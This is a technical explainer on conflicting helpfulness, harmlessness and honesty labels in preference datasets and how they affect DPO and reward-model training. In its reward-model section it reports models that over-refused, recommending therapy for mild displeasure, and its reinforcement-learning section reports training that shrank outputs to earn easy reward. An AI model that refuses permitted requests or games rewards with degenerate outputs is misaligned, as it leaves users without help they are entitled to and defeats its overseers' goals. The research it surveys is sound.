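# Conflicting preference labels across alignment aspects, and training on a selected subset

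## Preference data labelled by aspect, and how models are trained on it

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge, either a person or a language model, found better. Developers use such data late in training, once a language model can follow instructions, to bring its answers closer to what people want. In many datasets the judge gives a single overall label. In others the judge labels the responses separately on several criteria, or aspects, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. People label by aspect because a single criterion is easier to judge than a blend of several.

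Labels for different aspects often rank the same two responses in opposite order. The pair then has an inter-aspect conflict, and the developer has to train on the contradictory labels as they stand, merge them into one, or keep only some of the pairs. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept only some of the pairs. They ranked pairs by a conflict score called preference divergence, and reported that a model trained on 30% of the pairs could outperform one trained on all of them.

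### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The label gives only the order, with no indication of how much better the winner is. To get from an order to something a model can learn, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating the other is a logistic function of the reward gap:

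$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the chance, because it depends only on the gap. The formula also allows for mistakes, since a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time.

A reward model estimates these hidden scores. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\text{reward gap})$ over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high scores. With labels by aspect, the developer can train one reward model per aspect. If two aspects conflict on a pair, their models'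 reward gaps should have opposite signs.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The second term is a penalty on drift: the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The objective has a known exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$.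 Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. What remains is the margin:

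$$M_\theta = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(M_\theta)$ over the pairs. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin becomes $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.14, and the loss falls only to about 0.63. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move a long way from the reference before a pair stops contributing.

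Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-M_\theta)$. The weight is largest when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

The loss takes one label per pair and has no term for the aspect that the label reflects. If helpfulness favours one response and harmlessness the other, switching from the helpfulness label to the harmlessness label swaps the winner and loser and reverses the sign of the margin. Whoever assembles the dataset therefore has to choose which label to use.

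### Four ways to collect labels by aspect

The fullest design rates every response on every aspect. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-4 as the rater. The dataset has 63,967 instructions and about 256,000 responses, with four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 to answer each instruction. GPT-4 received all four responses to an instruction in the same request, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave an overall score.

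*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead used about 200 human annotators in the United States, who rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and 37,120 rated responses remained after quality checks. They rated each response separately because the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, while the number of ratings grows linearly.

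Of the five aspects, helpfulness rates the response as a whole, and the other four are supposed to explain that rating. Across responses, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but only 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), its correlation with verbosity fell to 0.06. A label based on verbosity will presumably often contradict one based on helpfulness, even if both ratings are accurate.

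Zhang and colleagues turned ratings into preference pairs by matching the response with the highest mean rating for each prompt with another drawn at random. They then drew one aspect at random and used its ratings to decide the label. This gave them 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback and 18,010 from the HelpSteer data.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead has separate labels on the same pair of responses for which is more helpful and which is more harmful, so a conflict is directly visible when one response is both. It also has single labels that weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. The dataset contains 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference entries, annotated jointly by people and AI.

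Ji and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label in training. Their Llama-2-based model, trained on the single labels, beat the model it started from in 84.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness. Trained on the two separate labels, it won 87.4% and 94.0%. The second run also used a different algorithm, with its own model of harm, so the difference between the runs can't be attributed to the labels alone.

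HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has separate pools of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model that offered two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for assistance and chose the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. No pair has both labels, and the two aspects are combined only when a developer merges the pools. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes models trained on the helpfulness pool alone and models trained on both pools.

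Published counts for HH-RLHF differ. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, while *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) gives about 160,000 in total. The smaller count probably covers only the first of the three tranches that Bai and colleagues collected. Cui and colleagues list 118,263 helpfulness pairs, which together with the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons add up to about 160,000.

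| Dataset | Aspects | Judge | Labels | Harmlessness aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 | every response rated 1 to 5 on every aspect | no |
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | people | every response rated 0 to 4 on every aspect | no |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | people and AI jointly | two labels on the same pair, and a single trade-off label | yes |
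| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | people | one label per pair, in two separate pools | yes |

As the last column shows, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer have no harmlessness aspect, so experiments on them don't test how a method handles the field's best-known conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues ran their public experiments on these two datasets. A harmlessness aspect can be added afterwards. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 model score HelpSteer2 responses sentence by sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, using a separate prompt for each aspect to keep one score from influencing another.

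Full labelling takes a lot of work because the number of judgements per pair grows with the number of aspects. For new data, Zhang and colleagues recommend a design close to that of HH-RLHF. They split the pairs into as many groups as there are aspects and judge each group on one aspect, so each pair needs only one judgement. They did this for 30,000 sales scripts from Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping platform, using a Qwen language model to judge truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness or linguistic style. However, one label per pair can't show whether aspects conflict, so finding conflicts requires predicting the missing labels, for instance with a reward model for each aspect.

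Before labels are compared across aspects, they must all be oriented so that a win or a higher score means a better response. Otherwise agreement shows up as conflict. In the harmlessness half of PKU-SafeRLHF, the formal "winner" is the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues also asked for the more harmful response, but *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same data as a choice of the more harmless one. A high verbosity score is not necessarily good either. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering model behaviour, reverses the HelpSteer verbosity scale because its target is concise answers.

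### One pair, three ways to label it

Take an invented prompt in the style of UltraFeedback: a user has spilled water on a laptop and asks what to do in the next hour. Answer A gives three correct sentences (switch it off, unplug it, take it to a repair shop) and admits that it cannot tell whether the data are safe. Answer B is a detailed ten-step checklist that runs on into the following week. It recommends a bag of rice, which does little good, and promises that the laptop will recover. A judge might rate the two like this:

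| Aspect | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 5 | 4 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 4 |
| Honesty | 5 | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.25 |

If a single aspect decides the label, A is preferred when that aspect is instruction following, truthfulness or honesty, and B is preferred when it is helpfulness. If the aspect is chosen at random, A has a 75% chance of being preferred.

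The mean also makes A the winner, but narrowly. A large difference on one aspect can outweigh small differences on the others, and if A had scored 1 on helpfulness, B would have won. The mean also weights all four aspects equally, which may not be what anyone intended.

An overall judgement could favour B if the reader badly wants a procedure, or A if the reader knows about the rice. The judge also applies weights but does not write them down, and another judge may weight the aspects differently.

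Cui and colleagues have some evidence on the last two rules. They trained one reward model on the mean of the four aspect scores and another on GPT-4's overall scores, mixing each with the same public datasets, and tested how often the models predicted human choices. Across four test sets, the model trained on mean scores reached 71.0% accuracy and the other 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one set, WebGPT, where the accuracies were 65.2% and 62.0%. The mean scores may have worked better because finer scores are more precise, or because GPT-4 saw four responses side by side when it rated the aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

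### Trade-offs and errors

Conflicts between aspects have two different sources. One is a real trade-off. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless. Both labels are correct, so checking them more carefully won't make them agree. Li and colleagues describe a milder trade-off between two of their own aspects, since longer responses tend to be more complete but less clear.

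Bai and colleagues measured the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on preference data for one did much worse than chance on data for the other. Random labelling errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, so a result well below 50% means that the two sets of labels systematically conflict. A model trained on both sets could still learn when to help and when to refuse, and larger models did better on both at once, so the trade-off on single pairs does not force a bad compromise on every prompt.

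The other source of conflict is error or noise in the labels. Cui and colleagues regarded GPT-4's ratings as subjective and partly random, so they gave it written scoring standards and had it rate a prompt's responses together. Human raters are inconsistent too. When Wang and colleagues had volunteers rank three models' responses by helpfulness alone, the volunteers' agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the laptop example, answer B may have received a 5 for helpfulness more because it is long than because it is useful. If that score were corrected to 3, the conflict would disappear.

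Conflicts caused by wrong labels call for different treatment from those that reflect real trade-offs. A developer loses little by discarding a wrong label, but discarding a real trade-off removes an example of how to weigh one aspect against another.

Authors also define conflict differently. For Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, a pair is in conflict whenever any two aspects give it different labels. Zhang and colleagues compare an aspect's label with the true overall preference. They assume a correct overall reward $r^*$, and a conflict occurs when the reward for aspect $k$ puts the winner ahead while $r^*$ puts it behind:

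$$r_k(x,y_w) > r_k(x,y_l) \quad\text{while}\quad r^*(x,y_w) < r^*(x,y_l)$$

Under the first definition, the laptop pair is in conflict regardless of which response is truly better. Under the second, $r^*$ determines which labels are in conflict. If A is truly better, only the helpfulness label is in conflict. If B is truly better, the other three labels are, and a majority vote among the aspects would pick the wrong response.

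Zhang and colleagues add that such conflicts arise mainly from poor data quality and much less from real incompatibility between aspects. This explanation matters because, by their count, nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples contain an explicit conflict. Their method assumes it is true, but they do not test it directly. It is easier to accept for truthfulness and honesty than it would be for helpfulness and harmlessness. Even so, their definition of a conflict does not require a labelling mistake, since a label can be correct for its own aspect and still count as a conflict. Their appendix gives another reason for doubt. They trained small reward models for the separate aspects, found that the predictions mostly matched the labels for the same aspect, and concluded that the labels within each aspect show no severe conflict. Labels that were mostly random would be much harder to predict. But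 a systematic error, such as a judge's preference for long answers, would be just as predictable as a real difference between aspects, so the result does not show whether the conflicts come from poor data or real incompatibility.

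## What conflicting labels do to training

The DPO loss depends only on which response each label favours and how far the model has already moved from the reference, so it is the same whether a conflict comes from a labelling error or a real trade-off. For a single pair, this is enough to work out where training settles when the labels disagree.

### Several labels on one pair

Suppose several aspects label the same two responses, A and B, and a fraction $p$ of the labels favours A. The winner now differs from label to label, so let $m$ be the margin with A always in the winner's place and B in the loser's. A label for A adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss, and a label for B adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average over the labels is

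$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero at a single point, where the loss is lowest:

$$m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of labels for A | Margin with the lowest loss | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | none, since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows | approaches 0 |

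In the laptop example, three of the four aspects favour answer A, so the best margin is 1.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means the probability of A relative to B has to grow to $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times its value under the reference model. If the two answers have 400 tokens in total, the probability of each token would have to change by a little under 3% on average.

When the labels are evenly split, the best margin is 0, which is also the margin of every pair before training starts. The model can't lower its loss on the pair by favouring either response more than the reference model does, so the opposed labels keep its preference the same as the reference model's. If one of the two labels was a mistake, it cancels the correct one. If both were correct, neither aspect improves on this pair.

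A developer can also weight the aspects unequally, in which case $p$ is the share of the total weight held by the aspects that favour A. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.8, helpfulness has a weight of 0.2, and the two disagree, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, in favour of the more harmless response. The size of the difference between the responses on each aspect doesn't affect this margin. In the laptop example, B is two points more helpful and A is only one point better on each of the other three aspects, but the calculation uses only the count of three against one.

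### One direction for every aspect

The gradient shows why the labels balance in this way. Write $q = \sigma(m)$ for the model's current preference for A, as a probability, and let $Y$ be 1 if a label favours A and 0 if it favours B. The gradient of the DPO loss for that label is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = (q - Y)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta m$ is the direction in parameter space that raises A relative to B fastest. It depends on the prompt, the two responses and the current model, but is the same for every aspect. The aspect affects only the vector's coefficient, which is the gap between the model's preference and the aspect's label. Vu and colleagues use the same formula to decide which labels are worth paying for. They replace the unknown $Y$ with an estimate $p_k$ of the probability that aspect $k$ favours A, so the estimated update is large only when the model's preference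 is far from $p_k$.

At the start of training, $q$ is 0.5, so a label for A contributes $-0.5$ times the shared vector and a label for B contributes $+0.5$ times the same vector, and the two cancel. If training on other pairs then moves the margin to 1, $q$ rises to 0.73. The label for A now pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.27, while the label for B pushes it down with a weight of 0.73. The laptop pair balances at a margin of 1.10, where $q$ is 0.75, because its three labels for A, weighted 0.25 each, offset its one label for B, weighted 0.75.

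A pair with evenly opposed labels is therefore different from a missing pair. When its margin $m$ is near zero, its average loss is approximately $\log 2 + m^2/8$, which penalizes moving away from the reference. If a developer deletes the pair, the penalty disappears and training on similar pairs can move the margin freely. This is an improvement only if training on those pairs moves the margin toward the right preference.

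Because the direction is shared, any step on a single pair that raises A relative to B reduces the loss for one aspect and increases it for the other. Optimisers that combine the gradients of several aspects can therefore find a compromise that helps both only across different pairs.

### One label per pair

In HH-RLHF, and in the pairs that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, each pair has only one label and can't contradict itself. Conflict acts through similar pairs instead. If plain gradient descent takes a step of size $\eta$ on pair 1, the margin on pair 2 changes by about

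$$\Delta m_2 \approx \eta\,(Y_1 - q_1)\,\nabla_\theta m_1 \cdot \nabla_\theta m_2$$

The dot product at the end is large when the same parameter changes affect both pairs. A second prompt might be about a phone dropped in a sink, again with a short, careful answer and a long, confident one. If truthfulness decides the label for the laptop and helpfulness decides it for the phone, the first pair trains the model to prefer short, careful answers and the second trains it to prefer long, confident ones, so each training step undoes part of the other.

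In the extreme case, the model can't distinguish such pairs and must give them all the same margin. The earlier calculation then applies, with $p$ as the share of these pairs whose label favours the careful answer. Zhang and colleagues drew one of the four aspects at random for each pair. With that method, $p$ is about three quarters if the ratings follow the laptop pattern, and the margin settles at 1.10, as it does with four labels on one pair.

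A model that can tell the pairs apart can learn to refuse help with a bank robbery and still give a full answer about a wet laptop, if the prompts show which aspect should decide. In HH-RLHF they often do, because workers wrote the harmlessness prompts to provoke the model. When the aspect is drawn at random, nothing in the prompt indicates which one was drawn.

If the dataset doesn't record which aspect each label judges, the model can at best learn how often labels favour each kind of response. The number of labels from each aspect then acts as its weight, whether or not anyone chose that weight. The developer can't reweight the aspects afterwards, or tell a disagreement between two aspects from inconsistent judging within one. If the dataset does record the aspect, the developer can train a separate output for each one, so opposite labels from different aspects no longer push the same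 margin in opposite directions.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, compared these options using UltraFeedback and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained one model with ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs from all aspects. Their own method gave one network an output layer for each aspect and sent each pair to the layer for its aspect. They also tested two earlier methods that keep the aspects separate. MODPO adds the other aspects to the DPO loss as weighted reward differences, and DPO soup trains one model per aspect and averages their parameters. Trained reward models scored the responses.

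With all the data, the pooled model scored 0.604 on helpfulness and 0.306 on honesty, slightly above the starting model. Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the subset where the helpfulness and honesty preferences disagree:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO on pooled labels | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
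| DPO soup | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Separate layers, helpfulness layer | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Separate layers, honesty layer | 0.605 | 0.360 |

Every method that kept track of the aspect improved on the starting model in both respects, while the pooled model did far worse than the starting model in both. The opposed-label calculation explains why pooling brings no gain, but not why it makes the model worse. One possible explanation is that the probabilities of both responses fall together. This can happen while the margin stays at 0, because the margin fixes only their ratio. The model would then produce more of something that neither label favoured. The scores alone can't confirm this.

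### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

The same calculation applies to reward models, because their loss has the same form with the reward gap in place of the margin. Researchers also first measured the problem in reward models. When Bai and colleagues reported the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, they knew of no earlier study of it. Besides the worse-than-chance results, they measured how the mix of data affects accuracy.

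They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons. For small models, average accuracy on the two aspects had a distinct peak near the middle. For large models, it was nearly flat across the middle and fell steeply only near the ends.

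In a second test, raising the weight on harmlessness in the loss from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models would do this better. They also mixed in data on a different skill, judging summaries. Large reward models lost no accuracy on either task, so mixing two kinds of data is evidently not enough to lower accuracy.

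Even with good reward models, many of the language models that Bai and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning earlier in the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score, whereas being helpful takes more skill. The data collection method made this worse, because workers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, which left few examples of good answers to harmful requests beyond the first turn. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

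In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined the internals of such models. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. For each size, they trained versions for helpfulness, harmlessness and both, with three random seeds per version. They then tested the models on 17 helpfulness and 8 harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks.

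The clearest contrast comes from XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and harmless requests that look unsafe. A reward model should prefer refusals for unsafe requests and answers for harmless ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent (chance is 50) before and after Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the neurons most active on the aspect or aspects each model was trained on.

| Reward model trained for | Should refuse | Should respond | Should refuse, neurons off | Should respond, neurons off |
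|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 71.2 | 32.8 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 27.5 | 70.1 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The models trained for one aspect nearly always preferred the same kind of response, regardless of the request. The model trained for both aspects could tell many of the requests apart, but it was less accurate on each half than the model trained for that aspect alone. The gap was much larger on some tasks. For dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the harmlessness model was right 95.8% of the time, while the model trained for both was right 41.6% of the time.

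Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the loss as "retention", the share of cases solved by at least one specialist that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. If all three models guessed independently on two-way comparisons, at least one specialist would be right 75% of the time and the mixed model would retain half of those cases, so retention would be 0.5 by chance. Retention was high on simple tasks, at 0.96 for one general instruction-following test, and lowest on tests with answers that look helpful but are wrong or off the point. On several of those tests the harmlessness model did better than the helpfulness model, so the two aspects do not always conflict.

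Even where the mixed model chose correctly, its scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. The opposed-label calculation predicts this, since disagreement among labels shrinks the optimal reward gap. In a related result, Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, while those trained on both aspects were slightly underconfident.

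The neuron experiments are harder to interpret. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness model, its accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness model lowered its accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They interpret this as evidence that the neurons for one aspect also suppress the other, but the XSTest results could have a simpler explanation. Both models' accuracy moved towards 50% on both halves of XSTest, as it would if switching off the neurons had only weakened each model's existing preference. If a model is right only 6% of the time on one half, any damage that makes it less consistent will raise its accuracy there.

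The evidence from the mixed models is stronger. The sets of important neurons in the two specialists overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for sets drawn at random from the same layers. In the mixed model, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons important to only one aspect lowered it by at most 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared set is about twice as large as either of the others, but switching it off lowered accuracy by much more than twice as much.

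They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two transplants changed its behaviour in the same direction. Scores range from −1 (never) to 1 (always). The score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, against 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two aspects seem to use the same neurons in incompatible ways on those tasks. The score on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, which is close to no pattern. All these models were small, and Bai and colleagues found that the tension harmed small models most, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

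### How the share of conflicting pairs changes the result

To isolate the effect of conflict on DPO, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, drew subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the preference pairs had conflicting labels. They did this for correctness and verbosity in HelpSteer, and for helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. On each subset they trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with both DPO soup and MODPO. They repeated the BeaverTails test of DPO soup with a model based on Llama 2.

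For each subset, they produced several models with different weights on the two aspects and scored them with public reward models. The best combinations of scores form a Pareto front, where neither aspect can improve without the other getting worse. As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the front fell for both methods and both datasets, and it fell more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soup and 90% conflict, the front was close to the scores of the model before preference training. The Llama 2 model started from a better position but showed the same decline.

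One drawback of less conflict was that the front became narrower, so changing the weights made less difference to the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that the data had become less versatile. For DPO soup, a more direct reason is that both aspects label the same pairs, so at 0% conflict their labels are identical and the two models learn from the same data. Averaging the models in any proportion then gives nearly the same result. At 90% conflict, most pairs train the two models in opposite directions, and an equal average cancels much of what each has learned.

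Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the losses of two conflicting aspects being exact opposites. Strictly, only the gradients point in opposite directions, and with equal weights they cancel only when the margin is 0. This inaccuracy matters little at the start of training, when every margin is 0.

The experiment shows that subsets with more conflict give worse results, but the subsets also differ in other ways. A response that wins on both aspects is probably better overall by a wider margin than the winner of a mixed pair, so some of the decline could come from less clear-cut pairs rather than contradictory labels. The poor result at 90% also doesn't show that a developer should discard every conflicting pair. Doing so would remove about 54% of the pairs in BeaverTails, and Li and colleagues propose writing better responses for those prompts instead.

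### Interference in reinforcement learning

Aspects can also interfere when training uses no preference pairs. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and receives a numerical reward for each objective. Their main test used maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared their own method with nine established ways of combining objectives, and counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved.

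Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 main runs, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. How often it occurred depended heavily on the model, with 18 of the 19 cases on two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives.

A control run ruled out general instability as the main cause. When Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model for accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they used all three objectives with fixed weights. Training also favored the easier objective in other tasks. Programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, while the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Short outputs are an easy way to earn reward, like the refusals that Bai and colleagues saw.

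Lu and Jiang derive a rule for when a small training step harms an objective. If $r_k$ is the reward for objective $k$ and $s$ is the combined score, a step of size $\eta$ changes the average of $r_k$ by approximately

$$\Delta r_k \approx \eta \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, s)$$

with the covariance taken over the model's own responses to a prompt and then averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose a model gives laptop answers A and B equally often and trains on their mean ratings, 4.5 and 4.25. B is two points more helpful but has the lower mean, so the covariance between helpfulness and the mean is negative, at −0.125, and helpfulness falls. In this simplified setting each step multiplies the odds of A by the same factor, so A eventually displaces B altogether unless a penalty keeps the model near the reference.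 DPO on the four separate labels would stop at a margin of 1.10. Merging aspects into a score before training therefore resolves a conflict differently from training on the labels one by one.

The rule explained only some of the declines. In an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of training prompts. It ended 0.04 below its starting value, a small change given a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. On the maths problems, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any objective, so removing them would have left the data almost unchanged. Yet accuracy with fixed weights still fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. The rule describes a single step, so it doesn't capture how small effects can build up over hundreds of steps.

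## Measuring conflict in a dataset

Before training, a developer can measure which aspects conflict, how often they do, and whether the conflict is likely to affect the trained model. The table lists four measures in increasing order of the resources they require.

| Measure | What it needs | What it returns | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement count | ratings of both responses on every aspect | share of pairs or labels in conflict | almost none |
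| Gradient comparison | about 100 labelled pairs per aspect, and access to the model's parameters | similarity of the training steps that the aspects call for | under 1 GPU-hour |
| Reward-model prediction | one label per pair, with its aspect on record | accuracy of each aspect's reward model on the other aspects' labels | a few GPU-hours |
| Alignment Dimension Conflict | one label per pair, with its aspect on record | loss of accuracy on other aspects after extra training on one | about 100 GPU-hours or more |

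### Counting disagreements

The simplest audit is to subtract the loser's rating from the winner's on every aspect and check the sign of each gap. Here are the gaps for five invented pairs, where the overall label determines the winner. Pair 1 is the laptop example, with answer A as the winner.

| Pair | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
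| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +4 |

The aspects disagree on pairs 1 and 4, so 40% of the pairs are in conflict. But only two of the 20 gaps are negative, so if a developer labels each pair by one randomly chosen aspect, the label contradicts the overall label 10% of the time.

The same difference probably explains why Zhang and colleagues count nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples as conflicting, while their main training set apparently has a conflict level of about 10%. They built training sets with conflict levels of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the results at 10% are identical to their main results. The two figures are consistent if the 30% counts samples in which at least one of the four aspects contradicts the overall preference, the 10% is the share of all aspect labels that do,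 and conflicting samples have about 1.3 such labels on average (30% × 1.3 / 4 ≈ 10%).

Pairs 3 and 5 have no conflict, but their aspects don't fully agree either, because some are tied. An audit that reports only "conflict" and "no conflict" hides such pairs, which can be a large group on a five-point scale. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, started from 43,080 UltraFeedback pairs with an overall winner and looked for the aspect that favoured each winner most. In 5,417 pairs, about one in eight, no aspect favoured the winner. When several aspects tied for the largest gap, Kim and Lee chose by a fixed order with helpfulness first. They assigned 14,169 pairs to helpfulness, more than to any other aspect, and some of that lead may come from the order.

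A one-point gap may also be noise. Zhang and colleagues warn that ratings with only a few possible values can be inaccurate. If an audit of the five pairs counts only gaps of two points or more, the three positive gaps on pair 1 become ties, no two aspects oppose each other on any pair, and the conflict rate drops from 40% to zero. It therefore makes sense to report the rate at more than one threshold.

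If the judge rates a sample of pairs twice on the same aspect, it will order some pairs differently the second time, and the rate of these changes gives a baseline for disagreement. Two aspects with the same true order would disagree about that often, so only disagreement above the baseline is evidence of a real difference between aspects.

The way a developer draws the pairs matters as much as the ratings. Suppose the gap on each aspect is an overall quality difference plus a random variation that is independent for each aspect and follows a normal distribution. The expected share of pairs with at least one conflict between aspects is then:

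| Quality difference, in standard deviations of the variation | Two aspects | Four aspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% |

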